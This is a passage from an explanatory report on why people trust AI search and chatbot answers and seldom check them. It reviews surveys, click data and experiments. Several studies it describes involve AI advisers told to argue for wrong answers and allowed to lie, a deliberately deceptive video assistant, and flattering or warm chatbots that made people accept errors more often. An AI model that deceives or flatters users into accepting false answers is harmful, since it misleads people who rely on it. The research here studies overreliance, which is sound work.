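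These levels of trust are probably higher than in Britain as a whole. Ninety-three percent of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, and regular users' odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times those of other people.

In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of the people who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them. Asked why, one person wrote that the answer is fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". The report compares this to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best.

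People lack more specific knowledge of the errors. Some respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues wanted to know what percentage of answers is wrong and which subjects the answers are more reliable on.

### What people say about checking

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether they check AI results, and got 890 usable answers. About 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

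The 75% covers a wide range of habits. Only 25% said they compare the result with another source, although others may do so without mentioning it. Some said they read the answer over for grammar, tone or relevance, which wouldn't reveal a wrong date. Eleven percent said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an error is hard to spot.

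Many people who checked AI answers mentioned their work, or the embarrassment of passing on something false. Many who didn't check said they used AI only for unimportant things, or that it had usually been right. Others felt that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Survey figures for how often people click through to sources vary widely with the group surveyed. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often do so. Reeves (2026) gives a figure of one in four for ChatGPT users in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment piece about research for a British publishers' association. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, cites 42% from the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, but this covers only people who use chatbots for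 news, who tend to be unusually interested in it.

The 33% who said they click "always or often" seems too high given the tracking data, in which people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. If that 33% clicked only a third of the time, they alone would produce about 11 clicks for every 100 answers. The surveys and the tracking data cover different people, but a gap this large suggests that people overestimate how often they click. The Reuters Institute warns that poor memory and a tendency to give the answer that sounds responsible may affect its click-through figures.

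Clicking through to sources is also a poor measure of checking. In the six-country survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to verify, those who distrusted the answers should have clicked more, though they may have skipped the AI answer and gone straight to the ordinary results. In the 2026 survey, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through to news sources wanted more detail and 44% wanted to verify the facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

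### An experiment that recorded the checking

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues directly observed whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They recruited participants through Prolific and kept 199 after removing inattentive ones. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random for each person, and wrong on the other three. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search without an AI summary, or use any other website. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

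The questions were ones chatbots tend to get wrong. One was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person and is a French territory.

| Way of checking | Never used it | Used it on a given question |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary website | 32% | 54–56% |
| Opened another AI tool or AI summary | 59% | 18–25% |
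| Sent the chatbot a message | 60% | 21–24% |
| Opened any outside page, AI or not | 28% | 62–64% |

People in the experiment checked far more often than the tracking data would suggest. The experiment probably encouraged checking, since it put a search button below the chatbot and paid people to take part. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

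The logs also show that counting clicks on citations can miss people who check answers in other ways. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. When people checked an answer, they nearly always ran their own search.

Most people in Yazan and colleagues' study opened ordinary websites either on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63 people). Only 54 did so on some questions and not others. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. At least 61 of those 115 must have opened an ordinary website on every question or on none. People seem to see themselves as more selective than they are, although some may have been suspicious on all six questions or checked some of them with another AI tool.

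Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened another page to check its answer. Their general trust in chatbots mattered most, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. People were also more likely to open an ordinary website when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues do not state what share of wrong answers people accepted, but their statistical model implies an approximate figure. The model gives a score *x*, which converts to a probability like this:

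probability of agreeing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

When the chatbot was wrong and had a neutral style, a typical participant had about a 35% probability of agreeing with it (*x* = −0.60), though anything from 20% to 55% is plausible. Not all of this agreement is overreliance. Someone choosing at random among the four options would match the chatbot 25% of the time. The chatbot also gave the wrong answer that came up most often in search results, so some people might have chosen it anyway. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

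About half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth raised *x* by 0.72, so a typical participant would accept about 53% of its wrong answers instead of 35%. The estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66) and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more in general. Yazan and colleagues conclude more narrowly that it leads people to accept errors, because the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth didn't change how often participants checked, and only seven mentioned it when explaining their decisions.

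People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, while those who opened more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could be a good strategy. But in their follow-up analysis, people were no more likely to get a question right when they opened more AI pages on it than they usually did. People who consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. It's also possible that people opened extra pages mainly when they were stuck, which would hide a real benefit.

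The same problem makes it hard to say that web searches were useless, but they may have helped so little because of how participants checked. Many said they looked for agreement between sources, and they saw the chatbot's answer first. When websites disagree, a person looking for one page that matches the chatbot's answer can often find it, even if the answer is wrong.

Some people also rejected right answers, especially when they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot. Trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so it made little difference to their overall accuracy on the six questions. Outside the experiment, where answers are usually right more than half the time, trust would help more often than it hurt.

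### False answers about videos

Fewer people checked in a larger experiment, reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026). In it, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about news and history using YouTube videos. Each of the three rounds had three videos and three questions, and the answer to each question was in one of the videos. Some people had videos of under a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes.

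About a third of the participants had only the videos. The rest could also ask an AI assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the videos. For some of them, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning.

Among people who had long videos, 51.3% accepted the false answers without checking them against the video, and the share was lower among the others. People much less often asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video. They did this for about 16% of questions with short videos and 14% with long ones when the assistant gave false answers, compared with 8% and 10% when it was helpful. So false answers prompted some extra checking, unlike in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but most people still didn't check.

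In the round where the assistant gave false information, people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer answered only about 20% of questions correctly. That was around 30 percentage points lower than people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Among people who had watched it, those with the deceptive assistant scored only 5 to 9 points lower than those without AI. The people who watched may have been more careful to begin with, so watching may not explain the whole difference.

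People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one, so most of those who accepted a false answer apparently didn't suspect it.

The 51.3% doesn't measure how often people accept errors in everyday use. The assistant was right for two rounds, which gave people good reason to trust it, and then wrong on almost everything. Møller and colleagues attribute the result to that trust. A real assistant that is wrong now and then would give people fewer errors to notice in any one sitting.

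### When a check is worth making

Not checking can be a sensible choice. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain from it, often without realizing it, and that overreliance is therefore not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Few people, for example, would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss without reading it. The researchers tested this idea by having people solve mazes of different sizes with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and concluded that people do respond to the effort and benefits involved.

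A simple version of this account says that a check is worth making when

cost of the check < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches the error × loss from the error

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and the person values an hour at $20, so the check costs about 67 cents. If 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and the check catches 80% of errors, it pays when

loss from the error > $0.67 ÷ (0.09 × 0.80) ≈ $9

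The 80% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows how large the loss from a mistake must be for a 2-minute check to be worthwhile.

| Chance the answer is wrong | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83 | $333 |
| 9% | $9 | $37 |
| 30% | $2.80 | $11 |

The right-hand column might describe someone who opens one cited link, sees that it is on the right subject and stops. A check that rarely catches errors is worth making only when a mistake would be serious, even if it takes no longer than a check that catches more.

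Checking can also do harm, because a bad source may persuade someone to give up a right answer. Suppose this happens with 5% of the right answers a person checks, and that giving up a right answer costs as much as accepting a wrong one. The benefit of a check then falls from 7.2% of the cost of a mistake to about 2.7% (0.09 × 0.80 − 0.91 × 0.05), and a mistake would have to cost about $25 for checking to be worthwhile. If people gave up more than about 8% of the right answers they checked, checking would do more harm than good, however much a mistake cost.

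By this reasoning, most people are right not to check most answers. Checking five AI answers a day for 2 minutes each would take about 61 hours a year, much of it spent on answers about films and sports scores.

Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour plus a bonus of £0.10 per question, so 2 minutes of checking cost about 42 pence of their time. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so a check that caught 80% of errors had an expected gain of at most 4 pence. The people who never checked made the sensible financial choice, and the 82 who always checked must have had another reason, such as wanting to do the task properly. Experiments like this show what people do when a mistake costs them almost nothing, so they can't establish how many would check an answer about a medicine or a contract.

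### Why people skip checks that would pay

Checking answers can feel like a waste of time even when it is worthwhile. Suppose each mistake costs $20, and someone checks 100 answers under the assumptions in the example. The checks take more than three hours, worth about $67, and save about $144. But only about seven of them catch an error. The other 93 leave the person with the same answer as before, and the person doesn't notice the money saved because the mistakes never happen.

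People may also skip a check because they overestimate how likely the answer is to be right. If someone believes that 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 9%, checking seems worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $83. They will skip checks they should make when a mistake would cost between $9 and $83, even though they have weighed that cost correctly.

Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that this kind of overconfidence is a large part of the problem. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model they used would nearly always be wrong.

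In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI for advice. A wish to save effort can't explain the difference, because saying "I don't know" took less work than asking for advice and choosing an answer.

Some participants in the later studies gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the second study, people with both AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the time. Their average confidence was 73.5, about twice that of people without AI. If those ratings are close to what they thought their chances of being right were, answering made sense to them because they overestimated those chances.

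Putting money at stake helped only a little, since it does little for people who are sure there is no mistake. People with access to AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. People without AI still did better, at 28% without money at stake and 33% with it.

In the last study, the AI advice appeared automatically, as an AI Overview does, so people didn't have to seek it out. When no money was at stake, people who saw it answered "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

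These studies measured whether people admit that they don't know, not whether they check. The stakes were also tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that some newer models got most of the film questions right. Still, other research has found a similar pattern. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, covers three experiments with more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton (2026), the business school where they work. Faulty AI answers made people less accurate, and rewards for right answers didn't eliminate the loss. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, as were people who got less enjoyment from thinking.

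Habit may also matter. Deciding whether to check each answer takes effort, which people can avoid by always checking or never checking. Someone who never checks saves time on trivial questions, but also skips the check when a mistake would matter. Others may not know how to check an answer well. Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues asked for quick and easy ways to do it.

Skipping checks also makes it harder to judge whether the next check is worthwhile. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. In the model, they find out how well the AI did only when they verify. Otherwise they have a vague impression that tends to be too favourable. People who stop checking because the answers seem reliable therefore lose the best way to find out whether they are.

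## Why experience with wrong answers does not correct trust

Even people who use AI search tools every day never discover most of the errors, because they seldom check the answers and most wrong answers have no consequence that would reveal the mistake. Anyone who gets soaked on a day that was forecast to be dry knows the forecast was wrong, but a teacher who puts the wrong opening year for a museum in a handout will find out only if somebody points it out.

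### How errors drop out of experience

Suppose that 9% of a tool's answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and that a user notices one error in ten. After 100 questions the user has received about nine wrong answers and noticed about one, so the tool seems to be roughly 99% accurate. In general,

apparent error rate = real error rate × share of errors noticed

The table shows how accurate a tool would seem to people who notice different shares of its errors.

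| Real error rate | Seems, if the user notices 1 error in 10 | Seems, if the user notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% accurate | 99.5% accurate |
| 9% | 99.1% accurate | 95.5% accurate |
| 30% | 97% accurate | 85% accurate |

Someone who notices few errors can therefore rate a bad tool higher than an alert user rates a good one. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the real share must vary widely with the subject and the person.

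Chance also affects how many errors a person notices. If errors occur at random, about 40% of people who ask 100 questions under these assumptions will notice none (0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40). If people learned of every error, fewer than one in 10,000 would see none in 100 questions.

Some people can't say whether they have ever received a false answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used such tools, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. One respondent who wasn't sure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

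People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. When they do learn how something turned out, it may be months later, or the outcome may have several possible causes. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad. Some questions about history or politics never get a definite answer.

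### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people need ground-truth feedback, which tells them afterwards whether an answer was correct. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). The questions were so hard that participants got only about half right.

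Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

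The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who got no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about.

Experiment 3 was a harder test of the AI's influence. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the AI had to talk people out of an answer they were sure of. Unlike in the first two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Some students had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line hint giving its answer without reasons.

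The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | AI right on the first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and right, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
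| 3: participant sure and right, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: participant sure and right, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

When people received feedback, they followed an AI with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the AI that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people and the one that had been right persuaded 38%, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

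To judge these percentages, it helps to know how many people would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated this from each person's confidence *c* in their first answer:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. If so, the expected switch rate on the fifth question is about 40% in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 3. The 61% who switched in Experiment 1 is therefore less dramatic than it looks, but it is still clearly above chance, and these students had just learned that the AI was wrong four times in a row. The 48% who switched in Experiment 3 is more striking because the expected rate was so low.

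In Experiment 3, feedback also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The AI's answer to the fifth question was wrong in every group. After feedback confirming that its previous four answers were right, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback.

Overall, the hints persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for the conversations. But when people received feedback, a good record made the AI more persuasive in both formats, and the researchers could not show that it helped more in conversation. People may have learned whether the AI's answer was a good clue, as they might learn whether to trust a gauge, while the arguments may have had a separate effect.

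### Noticing a falsehood without distrusting the source

Students who got no feedback still caught some of the AI's errors. In Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet by the fifth question, they were no warier of an AI that had been wrong on all the earlier ones.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This caution made some sense, because across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A disagreement with the AI was therefore weak evidence that the AI had made the mistake, and people needed someone else to tell them who was right.

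People's opinions of the AI also sometimes differed from their behavior. In Experiment 2, students correctly reported that the helpful AI had been wrong less often than the other two, but they followed all three about equally. In Experiment 1, participants with the always-wrong AI rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the last question.

### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, American adults recruited through Prolific had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%.

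These human advisers were not experts and had struggled with the same questions themselves. The researchers assigned the answers they had to argue for, which contradicted their own first answers about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The 83% and 65% figures are therefore not evidence that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor or a librarian.

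A good record made the AI much more persuasive but had little effect for human advisers. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right on all of the first four questions and 55% if it had been right on two. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. They may have received less credit for being right because they explained their answers poorly.

People also readily followed the AI before they had seen how accurate it was. When it disagreed with them on the first question, 83% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than build it up. The evidence that it doesn't grow is weaker. Their planned test found no significant rise, but they considered its baseline flawed because the AI was right more often on the first question than on the last. A fairer but unplanned comparison showed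 a rise from 74% to 90% after four right answers.

### What made people resist

People best resisted the AI's wrong answers when they were already confident in the right one. The researchers' model predicts that an AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who were right with 50% confidence, but 60% of those who were right with 90% confidence. Among people with 50% confidence, the AI was about equally persuasive whether its answer was true or false. This is a problem for search because people usually look up things they are unsure about.

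People who said they enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for a typical difference between people in that enjoyment. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they had answered more of the questions correctly on their own.

When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

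### How far the experiments apply to search

All the evidence on advice without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 included older adults, but all of them got feedback.

The advisers also differed from a search tool because the researchers told them to argue for an answer, right or wrong, as persuasively as possible. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake may defend it less strongly when a user objects. The questions were puzzles, and participants had agreed not to look anything up. Someone using a chatbot outside the study can open a link or run another search, even if few do. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may not have cared much whether they were right.

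An adviser that is wrong every time should be much easier to recognise than one that is wrong on 9% of questions. If students couldn't detect the first kind without feedback, they would probably do no better with the second over five questions. It is unknown whether they would do better over several hundred questions and many months, because each participant had only five conversations in a single session.

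### When people abandon an algorithm

Older research seems to suggest the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people quickly lose confidence in a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when its forecasts are better than their own. In one of the paper's five studies, participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions, each followed by the student's actual result. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

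People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and their confidence in it was about 2.5 out of 5, compared with about 3.0 among people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although they made larger errors than the model. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results.

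A few years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

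The two findings are consistent if trust depends on whether people have seen the errors. In the 2015 research, participants who had seen no predictions were more confident in the model than in human judgment, as the later work would suggest. Participants lost confidence in the model only after seeing its predictions next to the true results. Those predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so almost every one was visibly wrong to some degree.

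*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports two experiments on South Korean investors. In the first, 189 people received identical investment advice attributed to either an AI or a certified expert, and they trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 against 4.44 out of 7). In the second, 294 people received advice in three rounds. Some of them learned after the second round that the recommended fund had lost money, and their trust fell sharply. It recovered when they were given reasons for the loss, such as a slump in biotech shares. An explanation like this can restore trust without improving the next recommendation.

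People who read AI search answers usually have no correct answer to compare them with, so they don't notice the errors that might turn them against the tool. They keep giving it the benefit of the doubt, as people do with algorithms whose errors they haven't seen.

Most students in Experiment 1 still followed the AI after seeing four confirmed errors, so the visibility of errors doesn't fully explain trust. They may have followed it partly because they were unsure of their own answers. Another reason may be that GPT-4.5 could give arguments for its answers, while the statistical model in the 2015 research produced only a number. The hints in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were more like that model's output. After four confirmed errors, only 6% of people followed a hint, compared with 21% who followed the AI in a conversation.

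### After people notice a chatbot's error

Recent studies suggest that noticing an error usually lowers people's trust in a chatbot, but often not by much. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Few said they used ChatGPT less. One person went back to "normal 'googling'". Another became suspicious but wrote, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less".

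Some of those who lost trust did so during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example now cast doubt on "every answer AI has ever given me". These people had presumably received false answers before, but they changed their minds only after seeing one that somebody else had identified as false.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would pay for an AI tool after seeing it fail. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Anyone who expected the same success rate and cared only about the average payoff should have bid 50 cents times that rate.

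| Failures seen | Bid that matches the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell by only 6 cents where the tool's record justified a fall of 20 cents. People did respond to errors, but they valued a tool that failed half the time nearly as much as one that failed a tenth of the time. Average bids were also lower than the tools' records justified, especially for the best tool, so these people were not too trusting overall. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good request, or disliked the risk of losing money. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

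People may put up with an error because they consider it minor or expect the tool to improve. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's reactions to chatbots that apologised for a mistake. After a hallucination, 17.5% expressed distrust, but 20.1% accepted that AI makes mistakes and another 20.1% made their trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance. After an ordinary factual error, 9.2% expressed distrust and 18% called the error minor. Only 8.7% expected to change how they used AI. Patients seem less forgiving, according to the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, which cites two studies in which patients felt that a human can learn from a mistake but an AI can't.

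How people find out about an error also affects whether they keep trusting the chatbot. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave people false information, and then either the same chatbot, a web page or a second chatbot corrected it. All three corrections changed people's beliefs equally well, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. A user who objects to an answer and gets a correction in the same chat may therefore learn the right fact without becoming warier of the next answer.

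A friendly manner can also reduce how much trust a chatbot loses when it fails. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), people made seven rounds of investment decisions with a chatbot's help, and its failures damaged trust less if it behaved like a friend than if it behaved like a servant.

Trust also does not necessarily decline as people see more errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated an AI's advice on 21 patient cases. They trusted incorrect advice much less than correct advice even before learning which advice was correct, so people who know a subject can notice some errors without feedback. But over the 21 cases, trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in the other. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled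 systems*, a review of the research, raises the possibility that people who see errors repeatedly get used to them and stop reacting.

People may also be less averse to chatbots than to earlier algorithms because they can change what a chatbot produces. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up to the 2015 research, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can reword the question or ask it to try again. If the next answer looks better, the user may remember the exchange as a success, even if that answer is wrong.

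## What reduces misplaced reliance

People seldom find out which AI search answers were wrong, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them when to be careful. Making wrong answers rarer or easier to recognise can reduce misplaced reliance.

Some remedies also make people reject right answers. Suppose 9 of every 100 answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, and a warning makes readers reject 10 of the 100 roughly at random. On average, they avoid about one error and reject about nine right answers. The warning could still be worthwhile, because rejecting a right answer may only mean doing another search, while accepting a wrong one can do much more harm. But a remedy that made people doubt the wrong answers in particular would be far better.

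### General warnings

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a reader pick out the wrong ones. It also adds little to what most people already know. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents marked the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Those who found the wording helpful outnumbered those who found it unhelpful by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to 1 for "but AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies give specific advice on checking instead of repeating vague warnings, though new users may need more reminders.

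This exercise measured what people like to read, and someone may approve of being told to verify an answer but still not do it. Evidence on behaviour is less clear. Kelley and colleagues cite several experimental designs, including warnings and tools that help users check a text, which often improved error detection, speed or users' opinion of the tool. But Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-written did not make the messages significantly less persuasive. Such a label only identifies the author, so a warning about errors might have more effect.

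Readers also have to see the warning, which was the Guardian's objection to how Google displays its health disclaimers.

### Expressing doubt about particular answers

Expressions of doubt are more useful to readers than a general warning if they appear only in answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers are hedged, including 6 of the 9 wrong ones. Readers who reject all 20 avoid 6 errors and lose 14 right answers. They lose about two right answers for each error avoided, compared with about ten for the random rejections.

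Some evidence suggests that AI systems can reduce misplaced reliance by expressing doubt. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which first-person phrases of doubt lowered trust in an AI and made its users more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at spotting wrong answers when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence.

The benefit depends on that match. A model that misreads a web page may express no uncertainty about its mistake, and one that hedges on everything gives only a general warning. Companies that mark doubtful claims, as Google's orange highlighting did in Li and Aral's experiment, also risk looking less reliable.

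A model can also decline to answer. Results from the two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA suggest that this can prevent many wrong answers while losing very few right ones, though the models differ in other ways too.

### Passages and explanations

Another approach is to make checking quicker. Irons and colleagues compared three ways to do this in a study of 162 Americans, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. Each of the three articles had five answers to check, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong.

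The researchers asked the model to invent plausible errors. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35%.

A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by an AI.

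| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

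The two rows of estimates follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong and people caught a share *c* of them, then

accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.30 × (2*c* − 1)

For the passages, the left side is 0.184, which makes *c* about 0.81.

The group that saw explanations was the fastest of the three, but it caught significantly fewer of the errors than either of the other groups and was just as confident in its judgments. Most of the answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still scored well, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone comparing only overall accuracy and speed might therefore choose the explanations.

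Irons and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a passage gives readers evidence and leaves them to judge the answer themselves, while an explanation also recommends a conclusion, so readers may stop thinking critically. People who saw explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the passages or the full article, but their trust in the AI that had produced the answers rose.

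The experiment's design probably made the explanations look worse than they had to be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would judge whether each answer was correct and explain why, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. Participants also couldn't open the article to check the explanation. The result is good evidence against one-sided explanations, but an AI that gave the case for and against an answer might do better. Irons and colleagues cite research in which two-sided explanations showed promise, though they may not eliminate overreliance.

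The explanations also save less time than they seem to. If the same rates applied to a tool that is wrong 9% of the time, people would spend about seven and a half minutes checking per error caught if they used passages, and about eleven and a half if they used either the full article or the explanations. The explanations are quicker to read than the full article, but people miss more errors with them.

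Passages also lead people to reject some correct answers. At the same 9% error rate, people using them would judge about 84% of answers correctly, compared with 91% for someone who accepted every answer without checking. Even ignoring the time spent, checking with passages would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. This is a rough estimate, because people might reject fewer answers if they expected fewer errors.

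The problem may be worst for complicated answers. For simple facts such as a location, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and people with passages accepted fewer answers than people with the article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the three paragraphs in a passage weren't enough to confirm it. A link from the passage to the full page would let them keep reading.

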